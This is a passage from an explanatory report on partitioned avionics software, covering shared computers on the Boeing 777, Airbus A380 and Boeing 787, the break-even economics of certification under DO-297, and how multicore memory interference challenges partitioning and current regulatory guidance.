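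To test memory separation, the team confirmed that each partition's code and data sat at the intended addresses. This shows that the memory layout is correct, but a test of isolation would also have one partition try to write to another's memory and check that the hardware blocks it. The platform does not yet have the fixed schedule, the ports or the health monitor, so a program that loops forever could still hold up the others.

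## What did the Airbus A380 and Boeing 787 gain from shared computers?

Airliners ran partitioned software before ARINC 653 existed. Honeywell, an American avionics maker, wrote a partitioning operating system for the Boeing 777, which entered service in 1995. The trade publication Aviation Today reports that this system became the foundation of ARINC 653. Airbus then used shared computers across the A380's systems, and Boeing did the same on the 787.

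Under the older arrangement, each function had its own box. Butz, an Airbus manager, explains in the 2007 conference paper *The Airbus Approach to Open Integrated Modular Avionics (IMA)* that these boxes were outgrowing the space and weight available on an aircraft, and that airlines had to stock spares for a huge number of types of box around the world. Seehafer (2003), in *A380 Maintenance in Design*, counted 160 computer units on very long-haul aircraft, where electronics accounted for 10 percent of maintenance cost and 35 percent of delays.

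According to Butz, early attempts to combine functions saved weight and volume but not money, because faults spread between functions, made the boxes less reliable and turned troubleshooting into a major cost.

### The Boeing 777's two cabinets

Honeywell's Airplane Information Management System (AIMS) put ten functions into two cabinets. The functions included flight management, the main cockpit displays, thrust management and central maintenance. Each cabinet originally held eight plug-in modules, joined by a bus that carried data on a fixed timetable. Apart from deliberate duplicates, each signal entered the system once and was available to every function that needed it, which saved wires and interface cards.

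The cabinets ran software at different assurance levels. Central maintenance was Level D, cockpit communications Level C, and the gateway that passed data between the aircraft's buses Level A. Honeywell could still develop and verify them independently on the same hardware. Without partitions, the elevation rule would have raised all three to Level A. *Ahead by a Century*, a magazine article from the airline association APEX, reports that AIMS had 613,000 lines of code, almost a quarter of all the code on the 777.

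Each processing module also guarded against hardware faults. Two processors ran the same instructions in step, and a circuit compared their every input and output. If these differed, the module stopped its outputs before a wrong value could leave it. This did not catch software design faults, since both processors ran the same program and would make the same mistake.

Sharing also made spare capacity more useful. Boeing wanted up to 99.9 percent of departures to go ahead during the ten days after any failure. Honeywell met this goal largely by running extra copies of programs on modules already in the cabinets, which separate boxes would not have allowed.

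The 777 has the best service record to draw on, though the published evidence is limited. Witwer, who worked for Honeywell, reported in *Developing the 777 airplane information management system (AIMS)* (1997) that reliability was exceeding predictions after a year of airline service. Butz, who worked for a competitor's customer, was at least as positive, but described the system as at least ten times as reliable as conventional computers in the paper's summary and up to ten times as reliable in its body, with no failure counts for either claim. Aviation Today also links AIMS to the 777's schedule reliability of about 99.3 percent in 2002, but that figure covers the whole aircraft, including its engines and landing gear, so it cannot isolate the effect of shared computers.

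Some later gains came from newer chips and tighter packaging, not from sharing. The second version of AIMS weighs 32 pounds less than the first and gives off 39 percent less heat, but both versions use shared computers.

Integration was harder on the Boeing 777 than on earlier aircraft because functions that had once been connected only by the aircraft's wiring now had to work together inside the same cabinets. Witwer (1995), in *Systems integration of the 777 Airplane Information Management System (AIMS)*, called it the most complex such effort Honeywell's air transport division had ever undertaken.

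### The A380's standard modules

To avoid depending on one supplier's cabinet, Airbus replaced it with separate boxes of a standard size, called core processing and input/output modules. It owned the specification so that other companies could compete to build the modules. FlightGlobal reported that Thales, with the German company Diehl, won the work over Smiths Aerospace.

Standard modules were also a way to recover the cost of partitioning. Butz argues that the operating-system features that keep functions apart are so expensive to develop that they pay off only if the same computer serves many functions and several types of aircraft. Airbus therefore also used the modules outside the cockpit, for systems such as fuel, air conditioning and landing gear. Thales later adapted them for the A400M military transport.

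Before the A380, a supplier delivered a complete system, with its mechanical parts, computer and software. On the A380 the supplier delivered only the mechanical parts and the software, Thales and Diehl delivered empty computers, and Airbus put the two together. Butz explains in *Motor Mikroelektronik*, a later paper in German, that Airbus added up the processing time, memory and signal connections that all the functions needed, then added a reserve of about 50 percent. Up to seven functions of different criticality share one module.

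The computers exchange data through switches, which read each message's address and forward it towards its receivers. *State-of-the-Art Technologies for Integrated Modular Avionics and the Way Ahead* (Lukić, Ahlbrecht and colleagues, 2023) gives the network's speed as up to 100 megabits per second, a thousand times that of the older ARINC 429 link. Airbus sets up a virtual link for each stream of data, with a fixed route, message size and rate. Engineers now connect two functions by adding an entry to a table instead of installing a wire.

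Airbus did not let the most critical functions depend on this platform alone. Under its rules, the consequences of losing one module could be no worse than major, and those of losing the whole platform no worse than hazardous. A function whose failure would be catastrophic needed something more, such as a computer of a different design. Butz presents this as caution about a new technology. The limit applied to loss of the platform, and the separation between partitions still had to meet Level A.

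### Half the units or half the part numbers?

Published accounts differ on what the A380 halved. According to a picture caption from ESA, the European Space Agency, it was the number of processor units. According to Aviation Today, which reported Airbus's own figure in 2007, it was the number of part numbers for those units. A part number identifies a type of unit, so an aircraft can have half as many part numbers but the same number of units. *Thales technologies onboard the A380* (Fredericks, 2009) repeats Thales's wording, "halved the number of parts required", which could mean either. The Thales text is also imprecise elsewhere. It calls the A380 the first aircraft with integrated modular avionics, although the 777 had entered service with them 14 years before the text was published.

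The part-number reading is better supported because only that version comes from Airbus. The ESA caption cites no source, and its phrase "significant weight reduction and maintenance savings" also appears in the opening sentence of the Aviation Today article. The caption's writer may well have used the article and dropped the word "part".

The number of computers also casts doubt on the halving. Bieber, Castel and colleagues (2007) count more than 100 computers on the A380's main network in their slides on safety assessment, whereas half of Seehafer's 160 would be 80. The two counts may not cover the same equipment, so this is only a rough check. It is also unknown which aircraft Airbus compared the A380 with. Butz's 2007 paper, the fullest account from inside Airbus, does not mention a halving.

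Airlines spend less on spares when an aircraft has fewer part numbers. The A380's shared platform has 30 modules but only eight part numbers, because only the input/output card varies between types. An airline that keeps one spare of each type needs eight spares, instead of the 30 it would need if every module were different.

Butz proposed reducing the variety of modules further by moving the sensor connections out of them and into small units elsewhere in the aircraft. Airbus took a similar approach on the A350. AIN's *iDeck Simulator Lessens Risks During Airbus A350 Flight Deck Development* (2010) describes 21 processing modules of two types, compared with seven types on the A380, and 29 data concentrators close to the sensors. The designers wanted a single type of concentrator but had to use two.

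### The 787's Common Core System

Boeing's design for the 787 is more centralised. Its Common Core System has these main parts:

| Part | What it does | Supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Two cabinets | Hold the processing modules, power modules and some of the network switches | Smiths Aerospace, now part of GE |
| Remote data concentrators | Turn signals from nearby sensors into network messages, and messages into signals for actuators | Smiths Aerospace |
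| Common data network | Links the cabinets, the concentrators and other equipment by fibre-optic Ethernet | Rockwell Collins |
| Operating system | Provides ARINC 653 partitions | Wind River |
| Hosted programs | Include flight management and maintenance (Honeywell) and cockpit displays (Rockwell Collins) | Many companies |

Boeing itself remained responsible for integrating the hosted functions.

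Suppose a program in one of the cabinets controls a valve near the tail. A pressure sensor beside the valve sends its reading along a short wire to the nearest concentrator, which converts it to digital form and puts it on the network. The program reads the value during its partition's window and sends back a command, which a concentrator turns into a signal for the valve. If that part of the aircraft has 30 sensors and valves, a few network cables can carry their signals most of the aircraft's length, instead of 30 or more separate wires.

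The concentrators also connect older equipment to the network. A radio built for ARINC 429, for instance, can plug into a concentrator, so Boeing could use existing products without redesigning them.

As on the A380, the 787's most critical software stayed largely off the shared computers. Honeywell supplied the flight control computers in their own cabinets with their own power supply, because of what a Honeywell manager called the system's "very high criticality".

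GE announced in 2014 that a closely related version would serve the 777X, Boeing's successor to the 777. Butz's argument about recovering development cost also applies here, but GE did not publish how much the reuse would save.

### Promises and results

Published reports of the 787's savings come from Boeing's announcement of Smiths as the supplier, Aviation Today (2005), and Avionics Today (2014), which interviewed the GE manager George Kiefer.

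| Published figure | Compared with | When |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft lighter by "thousands of pounds" | Dedicated signal wiring | 2004, during early design |
| Avionics 2,000 pounds (907 kg) lighter | "Earlier-generation systems" | 2005, before first flight |
| More than 100 separate units eliminated | Separate computers, on no named aircraft | 2005, before first flight |
| Up to 80 hosted functions | No comparison | 2005, before first flight |
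| Weight lower by "hundreds of pounds" through less wiring | A federated system | 2014, in service |
| More than 50 applications from close to 20 suppliers | No comparison | 2014, in service |

The most widely repeated figure is a saving of 2,000 pounds. By 2007 Aviation Today was reporting that Boeing "was able to shave" off that weight, but the 787 had not yet flown. The figure was a design estimate, and Boeing did not say which aircraft it was using for comparison. GE's later figure is smaller but covers only the wiring, so both could be right if the boxes that were eliminated account for the rest. Neither is backed by a measured weight. Boeing also said that the system would help the 787 use 20 percent less fuel, but did not say how much of that saving would come from the avionics.

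The 787 was a new design, so Boeing's count of 100 units eliminated is relative to an aircraft that would have had a box for each function. The count also leaves out the equipment that replaced those boxes, so the net saving is smaller. On the A350, for example, the shared platform needs 21 processing modules and 29 concentrators, and Aviation Today's *A350 Extra Wide Responsibility* (2009) adds 18 network switches, for a total of 68 units.

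About 50 applications may cover all 80 functions, since a single application can perform several.

Butz reported results from A380 flight tests. The shared computers and network needed only minor changes and stayed among the aircraft's ten most fault-free systems. This is better evidence than a forecast, but a test fleet under the manufacturer's care may not show how the systems perform over years of airline service.

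Nearly all these gains are in weight, wiring, spare parts or reliability, and few concern assurance effort. The closest is that, according to Butz, suppliers integrated their functions on the A380's modules six to twelve months earlier than they would have on conventional computers. Airbus had given them software that imitated the modules, so they could test their programs before the hardware existed. They may not have done less work, though, and much of the time saved came from having standard modules and tools, not from putting several functions on one computer. Kiefer, for GE, said that a customer can change one application on the 787 without retesting or recertifying the entire system, but did not quantify the saving.

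Sharing computers also created assurance work that separate computers did not need. The maker of the A380's modules had to show that partitions could not interfere with each other. Because the technology was new, Airbus checked this again with its own tests after delivery.

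## How much certification cost does partitioning save?

The savings Airbus and Boeing reported from shared computers were mostly in weight, wiring and spare parts. Partitioning also lowers the cost of certification if the developer saves more on programs that no longer need the top assurance level than it spends on the partitioning platform (the kernel and its supporting software) and on integrating the programs on it.

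### The break-even condition

Partitioning saves money if

*N* × (*T* − *U*) > *K* + *I*

Here *N* is the number of lines of code that move to a lower level, *T* and *U* are the costs of assuring one line at the top and lower levels, *K* is the cost of the platform, and *I* is the cost of integration. *K* and *I* include only the costs that partitioning adds, since a computer without partitions also needs an operating system and some integration.

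As an invented example, suppose a computer runs 100,000 lines of code, of which 10,000 are critical. Assurance costs 100 units per line at the top level and 60 at the lower level, and the kernel has 10,000 lines.

| Software | Cost without partitions (million units) | Cost with partitions (million units) |
|---|---|---|
| Critical functions, 10,000 lines | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Other functions, 90,000 lines | 9.0 | 5.4 |
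| Kernel, 10,000 lines | none | 1.0 |
| Total before integration | 10.0 | 7.4 |

The bill falls by 2.6 million units, so partitioning pays only if integration costs less than that. The limit changes with the cost of the lower level and with the number of products that share the kernel:

| Cost per line at the lower level | Limit with one product (million units) | Limit per product with two | Limit per product with five |
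|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 5.3 | 5.8 | 6.1 |
| 60 | 2.6 | 3.1 | 3.4 |
| 80 | 0.8 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| 90 | −0.1 | 0.4 | 0.7 |

At 90 units per line, a single product loses money even if integration is free. Moving code only from Level A to Level B may therefore save little, because the two levels share almost all their objectives.

Sharing a 10,000-line kernel can save a product at most the kernel's own cost, 1.0 million units. Sharing matters much more when the kernel is large. In Aviation Today's *Reusable Software Components* (2005), a manager at LynuxWorks, an operating-system supplier, said that a kernel may have 100,000 to 200,000 lines and that one person can scrutinise about 20 lines a day. That is 5,000 to 10,000 working days. At 100 units per line, a 100,000-line kernel would cost 10.0 million units, while partitioning in the example saves only 3.6 million on the other functions. Three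 products would have to share the kernel to cover its cost, and each would then have less than 0.3 million left for integration.

### How DO-297 divides the work

Several companies usually share the work of integration. RTCA published DO-297 in 2005 to guide them, and EASA recognises its European twin, ED-124. Krodel and Romanski (2008), in *Handbook for Real-Time Operating Systems Integration and Component Integration Considerations*, list the six roles that DO-297 defines. Four of them do most of the work described here:

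- The platform supplier provides the computer, its operating system and shared services.
- The application supplier provides a program that runs on the platform.
- The integrator combines the platform and the programs into one system.
- The applicant seeks the regulator's approval and answers for the whole.

The other two are the regulator and the organisation that maintains the aircraft. One company may hold several roles.

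DO-297 also divides the work into six tasks. The FAA's draft circular lets applicants arrange them differently if they still meet the objectives.

| Task | Work |
|---|---|
| 1 | Develop the platform, show that it keeps programs apart, and document the conditions for using it |
| 2 | Show that each application works on the platform and stays within those conditions |
| 3 | Check the whole set of applications together, including the configuration |
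| 4 | Install the system in the aircraft |
| 5 | Manage changes |
| 6 | Reuse components in other projects |

Under incremental acceptance, the regulator can recognise the result of a task before the aircraft is complete, typically with a letter or a stamped data sheet. FAA's *Integrated Modular Avionics Development, Verification, Integration, and Approval Using RTCA/DO-297* (2013) quotes DO-297's aim of adding applications and keeping the existing ones "without the need for re-acceptance". Acceptance gives the applicant credit towards approval, but the aircraft or engine still needs approval as a whole.

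The credit depends on a property that DO-297 calls composability, which means that adding an application must not invalidate anything already verified about the others. Robust partitioning provides this because tests of an application alone on the platform may remain valid after others are added, as under Rushby's Alternative Gold Standard. According to Krodel and Romanski, before claiming credit the integrator must confirm that the configuration is identical to the one tested, measure the use of resources that the applications still share, such as the data buses, and agree on the approach with the regulator.

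### Carrying evidence to the next product

Operating systems were particularly hard to reuse because regulators approved avionics equipment, and an operating system by itself performs no aircraft function. A second customer also needed access to the first project's evidence, which was usually confidential. The FAA's *AC 20-148* (2004) addressed both problems by letting the agency accept a reusable software component, even one that is only part of a system's software.

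The first project does the full work with the component's developer, and the FAA issues an acceptance letter. The next customer receives the letter, a list of the objectives the component fully meets, and an explanation of the remaining work. If the component has not changed, the customer can take credit for the original evidence without seeing it.

Some certification work must still be repeated when software is reused. The same source code may compile into different machine instructions on a different processor, so the customer may have to run the tests again, even if the requirements and design evidence still apply. Hidden assumptions also limit reuse. Aviation Today gives the example of a graphics library written for aircraft that never bank beyond 90 degrees. The library would need new evidence or a stated limitation before an aircraft that banks further could use it.

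A manager at the avionics maker Rockwell Collins told the magazine that, under the older informal approach, approval to reuse software could take more than half the effort of the first certification if the project moved to a different FAA office. If each later approval of the kernel in the break-even example cost half as much as the first, approving it for five products would cost 3.0 million units, or 0.6 million per product instead of 0.2 million.

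BAE Systems reviewed the formal route for parts of the S-92 helicopter's flight controls and found that it would cost more than the traditional approach. Its software director saw a real benefit if the company had four or five very similar applications. Honeywell's certification manager saw a problem with incentives, since the first applicant does extra work that may help a competitor.

### What a change to one application triggers

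In the earlier example, one computer runs flight controls at Level A, flight management at Level C and a maintenance log at Level D. The log's supplier now adds a new type of fault record.

| Work after the change | Without partitions | With partitions, log stays within its limits | With partitions, log needs 5 ms more per frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assure the changed log | Level A | Level D | Level D |
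| Check the other programs | Both, unless analysis rules out effects through memory, timing and devices | Neither, if their evidence relies only on the partitioning | Flight management, if it gives up the time |
| Check the configuration data | Depends on the design | Confirm that it has not changed | Change it and verify it to Level A |
| Integrate | Test the programs together | Confirm the log's use of time, memory and ports | Check the whole timetable again |

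The extra 5 ms are expensive because the 100 ms frame in the example is already full. The integrator could shorten flight management's window from 30 to 25 ms and give the freed time to the log. The supplier of flight management would then have to show again that its program finishes in time, even though its code is unchanged. Leaving spare time in the frame can therefore be worthwhile, because it would avoid this recertification.

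A change to the platform can affect every program on it. In its draft, the FAA therefore asks for a change impact analysis at three levels: resource allocation, platform and application. It also tells companies to agree in advance on how they will inform each other of changes.

### What the documented cases measured

Published measurements of the saving in certification cost are scarce. One of the few cases with any effort data comes from the Dutch aerospace laboratory NLR. *Software partitioning for safety-critical airborne systems in practice* (Keuning, 2000) describes a certified helicopter device that manages the flight displays and the data that passes between them. Corrupting some of this data could be catastrophic, so the software that handles it is Level A. It shares one processor with Level B and Level E software.

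The developers considered assuring everything to Level A, because the less critical parts were fairly small. Keuning concedes that this might have taken less initial effort. The developers chose partitioning mainly because it would make later changes and additions cheaper. Performance nearly ruled partitioning out, because one of the processor's two methods of memory protection added up to 50 percent to execution time. The other added less than 5 percent, and the finished partitioning took about 1 percent of the processor's time.

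Building the partitioning took about 1 percent of the total development effort. Keuning says that the reduction in verification work easily made up for this, especially when the software changed, but does not report the size of the reduction. Still, 1 percent is easy to recover. At the invented rates above, moving 5 percent of the code to the lower level would cut the cost by 2 percent.

That 1 percent may be too low for an airliner. The developers built only the partitioning that this device needed. The paper describes control over memory and over calls between levels, but no fixed timetable like ARINC 653's. The partitions also separated parts of a single application, so the figure is little help in estimating the cost of integrating programs from many companies.

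Suppliers make larger claims. GE's *How Many American Homes Can Boeing's New Wide Body Jet Power?* (2014) repeats Kiefer's claim that Boeing has to recertify "just the new addition" to the 787, again without figures. The claim is plausible for the evidence about the other applications, but the integrator must still check that the addition fits. DDC-I, which sells a partitioned operating system, says in its *Safety Critical Software Whitepaper Summary* (2026) that test and verification evidence can transfer with a reused application.

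Regulators have not quantified the savings. EASA's *Integrated Modular Avionics* (2017), the proposal that led to its current guidance, predicted economic benefits from incremental certification but did not estimate their size. Its impact assessment scored them as two plus signs, compared with zero for leaving the rules unchanged.

Percentages in more recent work can also mislead. Nanda, Jahagirdar and Erabhovi (2026), in *A Model-Based Systems Engineering Workflow for Development and Certification*, report about 40 percent less integration effort and 30 percent less manual verification effort. They credit these savings to designing and testing the system as a computer model first, and cite papers from 2011 and 2012 for the figures. Their own measurements of the partitioned system concern timing. None of these sources compares the cost of certifying the same system with and without partitions.

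### Costs that grow with sharing

Adding programs to a shared computer increases the integrator's work. Two programs have data coupling if one depends on the other's data, and control coupling if one can affect when or whether the other runs. Among *n* programs there are *n*(*n* − 1) possible one-way influences, or 6 for three programs and 2,450 for 50. A correct configuration rules out most of these by providing no channel for them. For each one that remains, the integrator has to establish what happens if the data is late, missing or wrong.

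The NLR device needed this analysis even on a single processor. Its Level A software could read data from lower levels, so the developers had to verify that invalid data could not cause an uncontrolled failure. They also allowed only Level A code to start code at another level. Otherwise a Level A function might have called a Level B function that called Level E code, which the requirements forbade in flight.

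Some of the work requires coordination between companies. Krodel and Romanski use "commitment" for any assumption or limit in one component that another must respect, such as a maximum message rate. Companies have to record these commitments and keep them consistent across separate contracts. Known faults add work, because the FAA's draft asks the applicant to assess how each open problem in a shared service affects every aircraft function that uses the service.

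*Pitfalls of Designing, Developing, and Maintaining Modular Avionics Systems* (Reeve, 2024) recommends handling differences between customers through configuration files wherever possible, so that one version of the code can serve them all. But the files that control a Level A kernel also need Level A evidence, so each new variant still adds some work at the most expensive level.

Reuse also makes customers depend on the platform supplier. An integrator that relies on evidence it has never seen needs the supplier to analyse faults and keep the component up to date. Aircraft may fly for 30 years, but commercial chips go out of production much sooner, and Reeve warns that new hardware often forces changes in the supporting software and sometimes in the applications. Each new customer must produce a change impact analysis to find out how much of the original credit still applies.

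Reeve, who has reviewed avionics for the FAA since 1998, writes that most companies' attempts to build reusable platforms in-house failed after the first couple of years, largely because managers did not plan for the cost of sustaining them. His report gives no count of failures, and his judgement covers reusable hardware and software generally. Still, the break-even example leaves out upkeep, because it treats the kernel as a single purchase. If upkeep cost 10 percent of the kernel's price each year, it would add 3.0 million units over 30 years. That would wipe out a single product's 2.6 million saving even before integration costs, while five products sharing the upkeep would pay 0.6 million each.

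A replacement processor may also have several cores, which can invalidate the timing evidence behind the original acceptance. In *Incremental Assurance of Multicore Integrated Modular Avionics (IMA)*, Matthews and VanderLeest (2021) point out that DO-297 predates the use of such processors in avionics. They propose keeping DO-297's six tasks but verifying the partitioning with programs that deliberately create interference between cores.

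## Does partitioning hold when several processor cores share memory?

On a single-core processor, a time window isolates a program because no other program runs during it. A multicore processor runs programs on several cores at once, and the cores usually share a cache, main memory and the path to it. A window therefore reserves a core for a program but not the memory that the core depends on, so programs on other cores can delay that program. In *Use of Virtual Machines in Avionics Systems and Assurance Concerns*, a study for the FAA, Andersson, Chaki and de Niz (2019) conclude that these delays defeat existing isolation techniques. Avionics makers cannot rely on staying with older chips, because many vendors no longer sell single-core processors.

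### How one core slows another

Suppose the flight controls and the maintenance log now run at the same time on two cores of an NXP T2080, a processor whose four cores share a level 2 (L2) cache. The timings in this example are invented. Running alone, the flight controls need 12 ms of their 20 ms window. That includes 1 ms for 100,000 reads from the shared cache, at 10 nanoseconds (ns) each. A read from main memory takes 100 ns.

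1. The flight controls load their data into the shared cache at the start of their window.
2. On the other core, the log starts to process a large file. Each new block of the file needs a place in the cache, and the hardware makes room by discarding older blocks, including the flight controls' data.
3. The flight controls ask for a value they loaded earlier. It has gone, so their core fetches it from main memory.
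4. If this happens on every read, the 100,000 reads take 10 ms instead of 1 ms, and the program needs 21 ms.
5. At 20 ms the window ends, and the kernel stops the flight controls before they have sent their command.

The log, a Level D program, can make a Level A program miss its deadline even though it stays on its own core, in its own time window and within its own memory. The kernel has nothing to block. Unless engineers can put a limit on the delay, the elevation rule applies again and the log must be assured to Level A.

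The cache is only one of the interference channels, the shared features of a computer through which one program can slow another. Rapita Systems points out that the four cores of the T2080 can also saturate the L2 cache by using it at the same time. Even a core's private cache offers limited protection. Khelassi, Suchert and colleagues (2026) modelled the Raspberry Pi 4, a small commercial computer, in *Interferences within a certifiable design methodology for high-performance multi-core platforms*. There, everything in a private cache must also be in the shared one, so when another core pushes a block out of the shared cache, the private copy may disappear too.

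### Measured slowdowns

Engineers measure interference by timing a program alone and then again while the other cores run stress programs that deliberately overload one shared resource. *Measuring the Impact of Interference Channels on Multicore Avionics* (VanderLeest and Thompson, 2020) describes this method and reports that, on one customer's eight-core computer, a stress program aimed at the L2 cache stalled the entire operating system until the engineers stopped the program.

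Airbus Helicopters engineers measured that a single instruction reading from memory took ten times as long when another core was writing to the shared L2 cache (Aventini, Degot and colleagues, *The Multicore Conundrum*). A whole program would slow down less, since it does more than read memory.

In *SP-IMPact*, Costa, Moreira and colleagues (2025) timed whole programs on a Zynq UltraScale+, a four-core chip for embedded systems. One core ran standard benchmarks while the other three wrote continuously to a 1 MB buffer, the size of the shared cache. One memory-heavy benchmark took 9.83 ms instead of 4.37 ms, 2.25 times as long, and another took 1.72 times as long.

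Main memory can cause much larger delays. A memory chip consists of banks that work in parallel, each divided into rows. A bank needs about 60 ns to switch rows, and in the worst case it delivers only 64 bytes per switch. That gives

64 bytes ÷ 60 ns ≈ 1.07 GB per second.

Sullivan, Mamandipoor and colleagues (2026), in *Per-Bank Memory Bandwidth Regulation for Predictable and Performant Real-Time Systems*, confirmed this on four commercial computers. Peak memory speeds ranged from 12.8 to 204.8 GB per second, but the guaranteed speed was about 1 GB per second on all four. Manufacturers have raised the peak by adding banks, but individual banks have hardly become faster.

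The team then used one core to run a program that reads a large array and three others to run stress programs. On a Raspberry Pi 5, the reading program took 88 times as long when the stress programs all wrote to the same bank. Together the stress programs moved less than 440 MB per second, which is less than 3% of the computer's peak of 17.1 GB per second.

None of the four is an aircraft computer, and the stress programs were built to do harm, so the figure of 88 does not predict the effect on flight software. However, partitioning must contain a faulty program, and even an ordinary program can access memory in the same pattern as the stress programs. On the Raspberry Pi 4, three bits of the memory address choose the bank. A program that steps through a continuous area of memory 32 KB at a time, as it might when reading one column of a large table, would access the same bank every time.

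### The regulators' answer

DO-178C, DO-297 and ARINC 653 date from the single-core era. The Certification Authorities Software Team published the first guidance for multicore processors, a position paper called CAST-32, in 2014 and revised it as CAST-32A in 2016. Formal guidance then replaced it. In Europe, EASA issued *AMC 20-193 Use of multi-core processors* in 2022, and in the United States, the FAA issued the technically aligned AC 20-193, *Use of Multi-Core Processors*, in 2024.

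The guidance applies when at least two cores are active and any of the software or the processor itself is Level A, B or C. It assumes that each application stays on the core assigned to it at start-up. The applicant must identify the interference channels that could affect the hosted software, including any discovered late in the project, then mitigate each one and verify that the mitigation works. At Levels A and B, the applicant must also verify that the software's demands never exceed the processor's resources, and must contain failures that occur inside the processor. A safety net can contain such failures, for example an independent timer outside the chip that detects when the software has stopped responding.

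How the software can be tested depends on whether the platform provides robust partitioning between cores. For time, this means that no partition uses more than its allotted execution time, whether the other cores are idle or all busy. If the applicant has verified this, along with the equivalent for memory and other resources, each application can be tested, and its worst-case execution time measured, on its own. Otherwise, the applicant may test separately only the software for which interference is avoided or mitigated. The rest must be tested on the real processor with all the software running in its final configuration.

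At Level C, the applicant may skip the interference analysis if nothing on the processor is more critical and the safety analysis does not require robust partitioning. An applicant who skips it must test all the software together.

If partitioning between cores is robust, applicants can reuse evidence after a change much as they do on a single core. The UK's aviation regulator, the CAA (2020), commented on the draft guidance that later modifications put this at risk. An applicant who changes the system must show that the partitioning still holds or do the testing that the partitioning originally let them skip.

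Showing that partitioning holds between cores is difficult, partly because stress tests can underestimate the worst delay if the stress programs are poorly chosen. VanderLeest and Thompson argue that an execution time measured alongside such programs is an upper limit, because no real application could cause more interference. Results from Sullivan and colleagues cast doubt on this. On a simulated four-core chip, stress programs that read from all the memory banks moved the most data, over 5 GB per second, and slowed a program that was reading memory by a factor of 2.1. Stress programs that wrote to one bank moved less than 1 GB per second but slowed it by a factor of 6.2. A test team that chose the stress programs with the heaviest traffic would have recorded about a third of the worst slowdown.

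Engineers may also miss a channel. Bechtel and Yun (2019), in *Denial-of-Service Attacks on Shared Cache in Multicore*, slowed a program on an embedded board by a factor of more than 300, even after dividing the shared cache between programs. They traced the effect to the writeback buffer, which holds changed data on its way out of the cache. VanderLeest and Thompson accept that no procedure can guarantee a complete list of channels, because processors can contain undocumented features and manuals contain errors. They recommend expert review, with measurements to check the analysis. Formal proof does not yet solve this problem either, since work to verify the seL4 microkernel on multicore processors was still in progress in May 2026 (Heiser, 2026, *MCS Safety*).

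### Remedies and what they cost

The simplest remedy is to switch off every core but one, though the operator still pays for the unused cores. Aerospace Innovations' *The March To Multicore Processors Continues* (2026) reports that multicore chips are already common in aircraft, but most have a single active core. Sam Thompson of Rapita Systems told the magazine that this avoids a certification process that is "expensive, complex, and time-consuming". His company sells services for that process, so he has no obvious reason to recommend avoiding it.

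A milder version leaves the other cores idle only while a critical program runs. Suppose the flight controls run alone for their 40 ms per frame, and flight management and the log then run at the same time on separate cores for 30 ms. The work that filled a 100 ms frame on one core now takes 70 ms on two, provided the two less critical programs do not slow each other. If every program had to run alone, the second core would save no time. Khelassi and colleagues propose measuring how much each pair of programs interferes and preventing only the worst pairs from running at the same time.

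Cache partitioning gives each program its own part of the shared cache. The common method is cache colouring. A block's address determines where in the cache it can go, so the kernel can divide memory pages into groups, or colours, that map to different parts of the cache, and give each program pages of its own colours. The programs can then no longer push each other's data out of the cache, but each has less cache to use.

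Costa and colleagues measured both effects. With two of the eight colours and no interference, their most affected benchmark took 1.45 times as long as with the whole cache. With four colours and the other cores writing at full speed, it took 1.80 times as long, compared with 2.25 times without colouring. Much of the slowdown remained because colouring divides the cache but not the path to main memory.

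Memory-bandwidth limits restrict how much one core can slow another through main memory. The operating system or the hardware counts how often each core accesses main memory, and stalls any core that has used up its allowance until the next period begins. The allowance has to be small in case all the traffic falls on one memory bank. In the simulation by Sullivan and colleagues, keeping the slowdown of a program on one core below 10 percent meant limiting the other three cores to a combined 53 MB per second, about 1 percent of what they could read without a limit.

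Limiting accesses to each bank separately wastes less bandwidth than a single overall limit, because a program that spreads its traffic over eight banks gets eight allowances. Ordinary programs on the limited cores ran 5.74 times as fast on average as they did under the single limit, and the protected program slowed by 13 percent in the worst case. *Per-Bank Bandwidth Regulation of Shared Last-Level Cache for Real-Time Systems* (2024) applies the same idea to the banks of a shared cache and reports gains of up to 3.66 times. The memory limiter is a change to the processor's circuits, so avionics makers cannot add it to chips they already have.

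### How padding uses up the extra cores

Engineers can also accept some interference and increase each program's time budget to cover it. Suppose they move the 100 ms timetable, which fits on one core, onto two cores and find that any program may take twice as long when the other core is busy. The flight controls now need 80 ms per frame instead of 40, and flight management and the log each need 60 instead of 30. That makes 200 ms of work for two cores with 100 ms each. No arrangement fits, because even with the flight controls alone on one core, the other two programs need 120 ms on the second.

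More generally, if *m* equal cores run programs that may each take *s* times as long as they would alone, the work that engineers can guarantee is *m*/*s* times that of a single core. For four cores:

| Slowdown that the budget must cover | Guaranteed work (one core alone = 1) |
|---|---|
| None | 4.0 |
| 1.80, the Zynq benchmark with cache colouring | 2.2 |
| 2.25, the same benchmark without colouring | 1.8 |
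| 4 | 1.0 |
| 6.2, the simulated chip under the worst stress programs | 0.6 |

These figures are pessimistic for programs that rarely use main memory, because interference barely affects them. Bandwidth limits can keep *s* close to 1 for the protected program only by allowing the other cores so little memory traffic that a program with a lot of data to process might run many times slower on them.

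Interference through several channels may require a larger time margin than interference through one. VanderLeest and Thompson give the example of two shared resources that add 5 and 7 percent to a program's running time. If the cores reach them by separate routes, a margin of 7 percent may be enough, but if both are on the same bus, the margin may have to be 12 percent or more. Aventini and colleagues add up the largest delay from each channel and may then add a further margin for anything they have missed.

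A certified system can keep some of the processing capacity that extra cores add. In 2024 the FAA approved a Collins Aerospace cockpit display that uses all its processor's cores at once, for software of every assurance level. ASDNews' *Collins Aerospace Receives First-Ever FAA Approval to Increase Cockpit Processing Power* (2024) gives the company's estimate of 75 percent more capability than a single-core processor. Two equal cores would offer 100 percent more if neither slowed the other.

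Padding covers a worst case that seldom happens, so in most frames the programs finish early and the time set aside for interference is wasted unless the system can give it to less critical software.

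## Why is mixed-criticality scheduling theory hard to certify?

Mixed-criticality scheduling lets less critical programs use the time reserved for rare delays, and takes it back if a critical program needs it. Researchers have written hundreds of papers on the idea since 2007. Yet Burns and Davis, who reviewed this work up to the end of 2021, conclude that it needs partitions that can change while the system runs, whereas certified systems need fixed ones.

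### One program, several worst-case times

Vestal, an engineer at Honeywell, began this research with *Preemptive Scheduling of Multi-Criticality Systems with Varying Degrees of Execution Time Assurance* (2007), which conjectured that engineers assign the same code a larger worst-case execution time at a higher assurance level. For a low-criticality program, they might use the longest time seen in ordinary tests. At higher levels they might write extra tests to provoke long runs, and at the highest they might trace the paths through the code and count processor cycles.

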